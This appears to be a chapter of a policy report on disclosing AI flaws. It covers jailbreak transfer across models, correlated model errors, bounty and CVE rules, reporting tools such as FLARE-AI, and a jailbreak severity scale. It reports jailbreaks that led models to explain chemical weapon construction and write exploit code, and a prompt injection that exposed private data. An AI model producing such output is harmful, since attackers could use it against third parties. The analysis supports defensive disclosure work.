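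Different companies can customise the same open-weight model by downloading its parameters and training it further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions more often than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models do. However, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on the base model rarely work on fine-tuned versions unless the attacker accounts for the fine-tuning.

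**Separately trained models can make the same mistakes.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

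They also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

### How alike are the models really?

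In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), two researchers who had helped establish the case for monoculture questioned how people measure it. Two models may fail the same question only because it is difficult, just as two students who have never met may both fail the hardest question in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

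The researchers then found a problem with their correction, which estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. A weakness shared by all the models is therefore counted as difficulty. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other, but a correlation appeared when the researchers added models from other developers. They could not tell from the data whether the shared errors came from a common weakness or from difficult questions.

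This dispute matters less to someone deciding whom to warn than to a customer choosing a backup product. Ten products that fail on the same input require ten warnings, whatever the reason. But if they fail because the task is hard, a product from another developer will probably fail too.

Choosing different models seems to reduce shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for shared patterns in 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs whose writing differed most still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

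Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested backups more directly. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and let the programs vote on the right output. With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the share fell to 24%. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, which is discouraging because attackers look for those.

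Several of the 12 models were old or small, so newer ones might do better or worse. Human-written software can also share failures. Nogueira and colleagues recount a classic experiment in which programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies how far training can prevent shared errors, notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so accuracy alone doesn't force models to make the same mistakes.

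All of these tests measured ordinary errors, which are only indirect evidence about attacks. Similar models could also put similar vulnerabilities into ordinary software. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warned that programmers who rely on the same assistants may receive similar code with similar weaknesses. Each company would then have to patch its own version of the bug, and someone who found one version would have no list of the other affected companies.

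### Does customising a model protect it?

The third of the four differences Lohn and Hoffman described in 2022 seems to contradict the argument about monoculture. They pointed out that many AI systems adapt to their users, so a flaw may affect only one user's model. A phone that learns its owner's face, for example, might unlock for a deceptive image that would not unlock any other phone.

Making every model slightly different would protect most users from any particular attack, but it would make disclosure harder. Software vendors send everyone the same patch, and an administrator can tell from the version number which machines still need it. With models that all differ, nobody could easily say who is vulnerable, write one patch for everyone, or check that the patch worked.

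Whether a flaw is shared depends largely on where it came from. A weakness from a model's original training will probably survive light customisation, while one that comes from the user's own data, like the weakness in the phone, will probably stay with that user. Many products don't alter the model and only send it written instructions with each request, so they all use the same parameters.

A customised model can retain a vulnerability from its base model even when an exploit written for the base model fails on it. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* found that weaknesses in an open-weight model persisted even in versions that had received extra safety training, although an unmodified attack seldom worked on those versions. A company whose customised model resists a published jailbreak has therefore learned little about whether the underlying weakness is still there.

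Microsoft introduced this kind of variation on purpose. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, it announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would vary how it scrambled its code to make viruses and worms less effective, which Geer took as a vindication. Scrambling makes a bug harder to exploit on many machines at once, but the bug still needs a patch. Similarly, differences between customised models may delay attacks, but owners should still assume that the models have inherited the base model's flaws.

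### One repair or thousands

| How products share the flaw | Who can repair it | How the repair reaches the products |
|---|---|---|
| They call one hosted model | The provider | At once, for every product using that version |
| They are customised from one open-weight model | The developer can correct the base model, but each owner has to correct a customised version | Only when the owner replaces or retrains it |
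| Their separately trained models fail alike | Each developer, for its own model | Separately, and perhaps not at all |

Disclosure works best for a hosted model, because the provider can fix a flaw once and protect even products whose makers never hear about it. Comparing shared models to a crop monoculture tends to hide this advantage, since no farmer can cure every field at once. But a bad fix can also affect every product at once, for example if a new filter starts blocking legitimate requests.

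The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies and may not know whom to warn privately. An attacker can keep the flawed version and study it indefinitely. If the developer releases a corrected version, a company that has customised the old one usually has to repeat that work, which takes more effort than installing a PaperView update. Telling the developer first is still worthwhile, but the embargo should last only long enough to prepare a corrected version or practical advice, because most of the people who need the warning can get it only from publication.

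### Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently. A few companies, such as Cloudflare, patched their servers before the announcement, but others, including Yahoo, learned about the bug at the same time as attackers did.

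The patch for Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, was easy to write, but it was hard to reach everyone who ran OpenSSL, and no embargo list could have included them all. Many website owners also had to replace their encryption keys, because the patch could not secure keys that had already leaked. Reaching everyone who runs an open-weight model would also be hard.

Spectre and Meltdown, by contrast, were flaws in processor design, and Spectre affected chips from competing companies. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The chip-makers and the largest software companies worked on fixes in secret for about seven months, planning to publish on 9 January 2018. The news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed unexplained changes to Linux's public code. Intel had not yet told US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team. Lohn and Hoffman note that the fixes were slow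 to arrive and slowed computers down.

This is the closest precedent for a flaw shared by separately trained models, since several competitors had the same weakness and none had a complete repair. But a flaw in a hosted model is easier to address quietly than one in a processor, because the developer can add a filter without publishing any code. The first company to respond is therefore less likely to reveal the flaw, so the developers don't have to repair their models on the same day, although they do need to agree on when the finder will publish.

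### Two jailbreaks, eight services

CERT/CC coordinated a case of this kind in April 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven by the second. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of systemic weakness. This is more direct evidence of shared vulnerability than the tests of wrong answers, though two jailbreaks can't show how common such flaws are.

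The companies got different amounts of notice. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before it published. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave X only 17 days. The note gives no date for Microsoft, although it lists Copilot as affected.

Readers of the note could not tell which services were safe. According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement and marks the other companies' status as unknown. DeepSeek called the first problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as affected in one place and "Not Affected" in another.

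Disclosure had been simpler in an earlier case with one vendor. In January, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. Christopher Cullen, who wrote both notes, included a reply thanking the researcher for disclosing it.

CERT/CC at least contacted everyone. Without a coordinator, the finder has to do it, because companies don't normally pass on the reports they receive, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI*. Each company has its own form and its own definition of a flaw, and a non-disclosure agreement with one may forbid the finder to tell the others. Longpre and colleagues have built a form that can send one report to several developers and coordinators.

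A shared form would save time, but somebody still has to decide who should receive the report. The finder can try the flaw on the main competing models, which usually takes minutes, then notify every affected developer on the same day and give them all the same publication date. Waiting for the slowest developer would leave the other developers' customers uninformed, so if some haven't responded by that date, the finder can publish a warning that names the affected services but leaves out the working prompt.

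## Is there a bug bounty, a CVE or a CERT for AI?

PaperView's researcher could rely on existing institutions. The CVE catalogue gave her bug a number everyone could refer to, and CERT/CC would have stepped in if the volunteers had not answered. A larger vendor might also have paid her a bug bounty. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on eight chatbots gets some of the same help. Several AI companies run bounties, the CVE catalogue lists some AI flaws, and CERT/CC has published notes on jailbreaks, but many AI flaws fall outside all three.

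### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for policies by checking bug bounty platforms, search results and security.txt, a standard file that tells researchers where to report a website's flaws.

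Piao and colleagues found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address or something similar. The policies of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted all 264 companies into three profiles.

| Profile | Companies | How they treat reports of AI flaws | Examples |
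|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | The policy covers AI flaws or gives a separate address for them | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | The policy doesn't mention AI | Cursor, Intel, Samsung |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no channel for any flaw, and 7 refuse reports about AI | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

The labels exaggerate the differences between the companies. Most "restrictive" companies have not refused anything, and many may be young firms that have no security team yet. A "silent" company may accept reports of AI flaws in practice. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, doesn't mention AI, but the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Among the proactive companies, only nine gave researchers detailed guidance. Another 29 added AI to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI, sent AI issues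 to a separate channel that paid nothing.

Some policies list the kinds of AI flaw that a company will or won't consider. The table counts how many policies accept or exclude each kind.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
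| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of AI flaws that do the kind of damage their security staff already handle, such as leaking a customer's data or the company's own property. They are much less willing to accept reports about the content a model produces. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Of 33 bounty programs that published their rates for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

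Piao and colleagues matched the companies to 320 reported AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The true mismatch is probably smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and an offensive chatbot is more likely to make the news than a quietly repaired data leak.

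### Why Google turns jailbreaks away

Google is one of the nine companies with detailed guidance, but it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. According to Piao and colleagues, Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

The first reason makes sense for most software. A customer who finds a way to change the colours on her own screen harms nobody else. But a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon can harm people outside the session. The second reason is true as far as anyone knows, but a developer can still block the reported jailbreak. Google also accepts reports of some prompt injections, which nobody can fully prevent either.

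Google has also said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, tried these tools and found that they could mark an answer as unsafe or report illegal content, but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. They also argue that fixes need not take long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

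Other companies offer even less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing more can't know whether it is safe to publish.

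### Paid to keep quiet

OpenAI's general bounty also excludes problems with its models' behaviour, on the grounds that they "cannot be fixed directly". OpenAI and Anthropic do both pay for jailbreaks that make their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but through separate programmes that researchers have to apply to join.

Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's participants may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.

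A software embargo ends when the vendor releases a patch or the deadline passes, but these agreements have no end date. They therefore keep the private disclosure used in CVD without the threat of publication.

There is a good argument for some permanent secrecy, because a slightly altered jailbreak may still work after the fix, and instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous whatever happens to the model. This justifies hiding the prompt and the model's answer, but not the jailbreak's existence, how many kinds of request it unlocked or how long the developer took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements along these lines, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers. Neither is neutral, since both work on testing models and want the system to change, but the contract terms they quote support their main complaint.

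Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. After the US government interrupted access to Claude Fable 5, the company opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected vendors, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons because of government pressure. Another possible reason is that software can be patched against a cyberattack, while people have no equivalent protection against a nerve agent.

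### Which AI flaws can have a CVE

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid them to decide whether to assign one solely on the type of technology, and name AI as an example. An AI flaw therefore has to pass the same tests as any other. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* counts this provision among the biggest changes in version 4.0.

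The flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system unavailable. The entry must also name at least one product that is or might be affected. The rules don't require a patch, so a flaw isn't excluded just because the model is hard to repair.

Some prompt injections pass easily. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, through which an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The entry, CVE-2024-3303, gives the exact range of affected versions, just as PaperView's would. In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 vulnerabilities under the same type of weakness. There are probably more, because the rules recommend this classification system but don't require it.

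Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Under the rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. A filter for dangerous requests is a good example of imperfect detection. But the rules also define a vulnerability partly as a way to violate a security policy, which a jailbreak arguably does. An organisation that can't decide is supposed to assign an identifier, so two careful organisations could reach opposite decisions about the same jailbreak if only one of them is unsure.

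The table applies the rules to five findings.

| Finding | Can it have a CVE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a library that lets a malicious model file run commands | Yes | It is an ordinary software vulnerability |
| The prompt injection in GitLab | Yes, and it has one | It exposes private data in a named product |
| A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | It gets past imperfect detection, and no system is broken into |
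| A chatbot that gets 3% of medical questions wrong | No | There is no attacker and no security impact |
| A method of imitating any person's voice | No | There is no affected product |

The CVE catalogue records breaches of computer security, so it isn't a list of the most dangerous AI flaws. One of the newest prompt injections on CIRCL's list lets a logged-in user read an assistant's hidden instructions, which may be harmless. It has a CVE, while a jailbreak that could help someone hurt thousands of people may not qualify for one.

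The rules also limit the use of non-disclosure agreements. A vendor that assigns its own identifiers normally gets the first chance to number a flaw in its products, but it loses that privilege if researchers can contact it only under terms that restrict assigning and publishing an identifier. So a company can't use a restrictive bounty contract to keep a qualifying flaw out of the catalogue unless the finder has already signed it.

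### Discussion since 2025

The CVE programme has discussed special guidance for AI since at least January 2025, when its AI working group was drafting "guardrails" for assigning identifiers, according to notes from the CVE Program (2025). The same notes report that a survey on the subject had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications built on models, and relatively few in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position in its title.

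This approach works for GitLab, whose programmers can limit what the model can read. It works less well when the weakness comes from a base model. Under the rules, products share an identifier only if they contain the same vulnerable code, and it is unclear how that applies to a model's parameters. The single jailbreak prompt that CERT/CC found to work on eight services might need several identifiers. An administrator who looks up the model's name would also learn little if the products she manages don't reveal which model they use.

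The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report support for better data standards at a July 2026 conference, but no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

The programme has moved faster to involve AI companies as finders of bugs. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the programme, told a conference that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in it, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which such companies could assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities their models discover. A person has to check each finding, and the AI company must leave the numbering to the vendor if the vendor already assigns its own. This should help with the flood of bugs in ordinary software, but it doesn't help someone who has found a flaw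 in an AI company's own model.

### Judging a model by its own description

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They start from the fact that everyone expects a model to make mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, its maker may add that email to the training data and do nothing else. But if a simple recipe gets any email past the filter, the filter has a real flaw. Thousands of missed emails fall between these two cases and may or may not show that something is wrong.

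CVE uses one definition of a vulnerability for all products. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would instead judge each system against its model card, a document in which the developer states the system's purpose and known limits. The developer of a malware detector might state that it flags at most one in every thousand harmless files, and that it can't recognise files compressed in a certain way. A researcher who found that it flagged five in every thousand could report a flaw, but one who fooled it with a file compressed that way could not.

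The researcher would submit sample inputs, the resulting outputs and an explanation of how these contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine data that the developer didn't want to publish, which would help when the two sides disagree about whether the samples are typical. Software would then rerun the samples on later versions of the model, because retraining can bring an old flaw back.

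The obvious weakness is that developers write their own model cards, so a developer could limit what counts as a flaw by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues noticed that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while the French company Mistral's was too sparse to support many reports. They propose adding a use to the card once enough people rely on the model for it, even if the developer didn't intend that use, though someone would still have to decide how many people are enough.

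*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a bounty along these lines, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Members of OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and decided how to change the model's documentation. They paid participants who showed that the public needed a clearer account of what the model was for, what it could do or how it could cause harm. McGregor and colleagues drew mostly practical lessons about how to run the reporting process, what a report should contain and who should staff the programme.

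Paying for corrections to the documentation avoids the problem of flaws that have no patch, because a developer can always correct a false description, even if it doesn't know how to fix the model. But this protects only people who read the description and can choose another product, and it does nothing to stop an attacker.

### A report and its recipients

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises three changes that a group of 34 authors asked for in 2025: a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers and a centre to pass reports on.

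The standard report would identify the system and the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the researcher should also measure how often the bad output appears.

Researchers need legal protection because a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and testing a model can involve both. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to sue anyone who follows published rules for testing. Piao and colleagues found some promise of this kind in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such a promise may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the same policy excludes jailbreaks.

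The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive flaw reports and send them to everyone who could help, including the suppliers of training data and the companies that build products on a model. The person who finds a flaw often can't reach all of them because companies don't always say whose model they use.

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, provides part of this service. They first reviewed 12 existing reporting systems and found that none of this group, taken as a whole, suited finders or recipients very well. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this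 information to decide which reports to handle first.

A report passes through FLARE-AI in four steps:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and goes no further, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.
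2. The form asks only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that people and software can both read. The finder can download it, and FLARE-AI doesn't have to store a copy.
4. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the product the finder named. The finder chooses among dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators, and FLARE-AI sends them all the same report.

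This removes a lot of tedious work, but delivering reports is the easy part of CERT/CC's job. CERT/CC also follows up with vendors who don't answer and tries to get competitors to agree on a disclosure date. FLARE-AI can't make anyone reply, though a finder can choose CERT/CC as a recipient. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster.

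Government efforts have also relied on companies' goodwill. Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes For More Information Sharing* (2025) describes guidance on how AI companies can voluntarily share security information with agencies and each other.

### Is the problem effort or the flaws themselves?

Much of what is missing would take only effort to add and doesn't depend on how language models work. Any of the 96 companies without a channel could publish an email address today. SpaceXAI could answer its email, and OpenAI could put an end date in its non-disclosure agreement.

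Identifiers are harder to adapt to AI. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* notes that the usual classifications assume a defect with a clear cause, steps to reproduce it, a list of affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. PaperView's malformed file crashes every unpatched version every time, but a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to a prompt on one attempt and refuse the same prompt on the next.

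If a prompt triggers a flaw 2% of the time, a developer who tries it 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the flaw, and might honestly reply that the report is wrong. Checking a repair takes even more work. If the repair only reduced the rate to 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Meta excludes AI flaws that nobody can reproduce consistently, which is convenient for its staff but would rule out this one.

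Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models often can't tell which version they are using, and that after the developer changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw. By contrast, anyone who has kept a copy of the old PaperView can still check its CVE entry.

An identifier is still possible. A database could record that a certain prompt succeeded in 12 of 600 attempts on a named model on a given day. That claim is precise, and others could test it if they acted quickly. The standard report that Longpre and Appel describe already includes most of these details. The identifier would be less useful than a CVE, because a customer of a hosted model has no patch to install and no version number to check. It would still let eight developers, a journalist and a government agency know that they are discussing the same jailbreak, although they would also have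 to agree on how serious it is.

The software institutions can be extended to AI flaws, though this takes more statistics and leaves less certainty about when a flaw is gone. Capability findings can't be handled the same way, because bounties pay for flaws in a company's own products and a CVE needs an affected product. FLARE-AI accepts reports of "hazards", which could include a method of imitating voices. But it suggests recipients according to the product, and its list consists of AI developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, not the banks and telephone companies that could act against voice fraud. The coordinator for dual-use capabilities proposed in 2024 was meant to find such defenders, but nothing described here does that job.

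## Who decides how serious an AI flaw is?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and as a result the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Software researchers can rate flaws with CVSS, but AI developers had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale shortly after public access resumed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

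Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards that block risky cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the calls between companies and officials.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
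| By 11 June | Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
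| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again worldwide |

The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public waited one more day for Fable 5.

Amazon first told the vendor privately, as PaperView's researcher had. But Jassy already had a call with White House officials about something else, and he mentioned the jailbreak. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). While PaperView's volunteers had 90 days, an Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

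### Three accounts of one jailbreak

The government argued that Anthropic had refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused to do either. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said officials had imposed the controls reluctantly and that he wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging.

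Anthropic disputed both the refusal and the danger. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company said it had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that it had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated that task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

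Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argues that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, which makes her the best independent source on it, although Anthropic chose her. She also sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department.

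The public evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak, but it comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests and from one reader. Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The same report said Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved. Senator Mark Warner suggested another motive, telling CyberScoop that the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic. The directive therefore doesn't reliably show how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

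An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with the British tests that had found GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the same British institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 across many kinds of request within six hours. The official may have had a real difference in mind, since Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but the government did not publish a comparison.

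To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to a weaker model. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do routine programming all day. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same work, the filter slows defenders without taking anything away from attackers. The inconvenience was worth it if the jailbreak was as severe as the government believed, but the two sides had no agreed way to measure severity.

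### What CVSS measures

People usually quote the CVSS base score, which combines how easily an attacker can use a bug with how much damage it allows. To use the PaperView bug, an attacker has to persuade somebody to open a file, which lowers the score. But he needs no account on the victim's computer, and once the file is open he can read, change or delete whatever the victim can. Under CVSS 3.1, a bug like this normally scores 7.8 out of 10.

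All of this describes PaperView, and anyone with a copy of the program can check it. Finding a worse bug in another PDF reader doesn't change the score. Two people may disagree about the score, as Microsoft and the US database did over EchoLeak, but they are answering the same questions about the same product.

Security teams have learned not to rely on the CVSS base score alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the score leaves out whether attackers are using the bug, whether they can reach the affected machine and how much that machine matters. CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision process that considers such factors. Another system estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability within the next 30 days.

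### Scoring two jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The table applies the four criteria to two hypothetical jailbreaks, both posted on a popular forum. The mild one makes a model find a bug that free scanning programs also find. The severe one makes a model write working exploits for unknown bugs in many kinds of software, which no other available tool can do.

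| Criterion | What the scorer asks | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, because free scanners do the same | Highest, because it greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and attack tasks does it work? | Not scored | High: many kinds of software and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill turn it into a working attack? | Not scored | High: it works on the first try |
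| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Not scored | Highest, because it is public |
| **Result** | | **CJS-0** | **CJS-4** |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the mild jailbreak gets CJS-0 even though anyone can find and use it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's own examples that follow the same pattern. A public prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and an exercise from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

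For other jailbreaks, the scorer adds up the four numbers to get a provisional level, then may raise it but never lower it. This helps when the total understates how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose a jailbreak takes months of specialist work to find and reveals only one bug, but the bug is new, critical and in software that every bank uses. The jailbreak would get low marks for breadth and discoverability, but the scorer could still raise its level.

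Disclosure also changes the score. If the finder of the severe jailbreak had told only Anthropic, its discoverability would have been zero, but PaperView's base score does not change with publication. A measure of present danger can reasonably count secrecy, but secrecy is a bad reason to postpone a repair, because the score could jump as soon as somebody else posts the same technique.

### Why the rating changes

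Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak with the same result today would have no capability gain, because attackers can already find the bug with any scanner.

A rating can rise too. If a jailbreak developed on a weak model also works on its much stronger successor, it may give attackers a new capability. A CJS rating should therefore include a date and the model's name, and someone should redo it when the model or competing models change, whereas a CVSS base score rarely needs updating.

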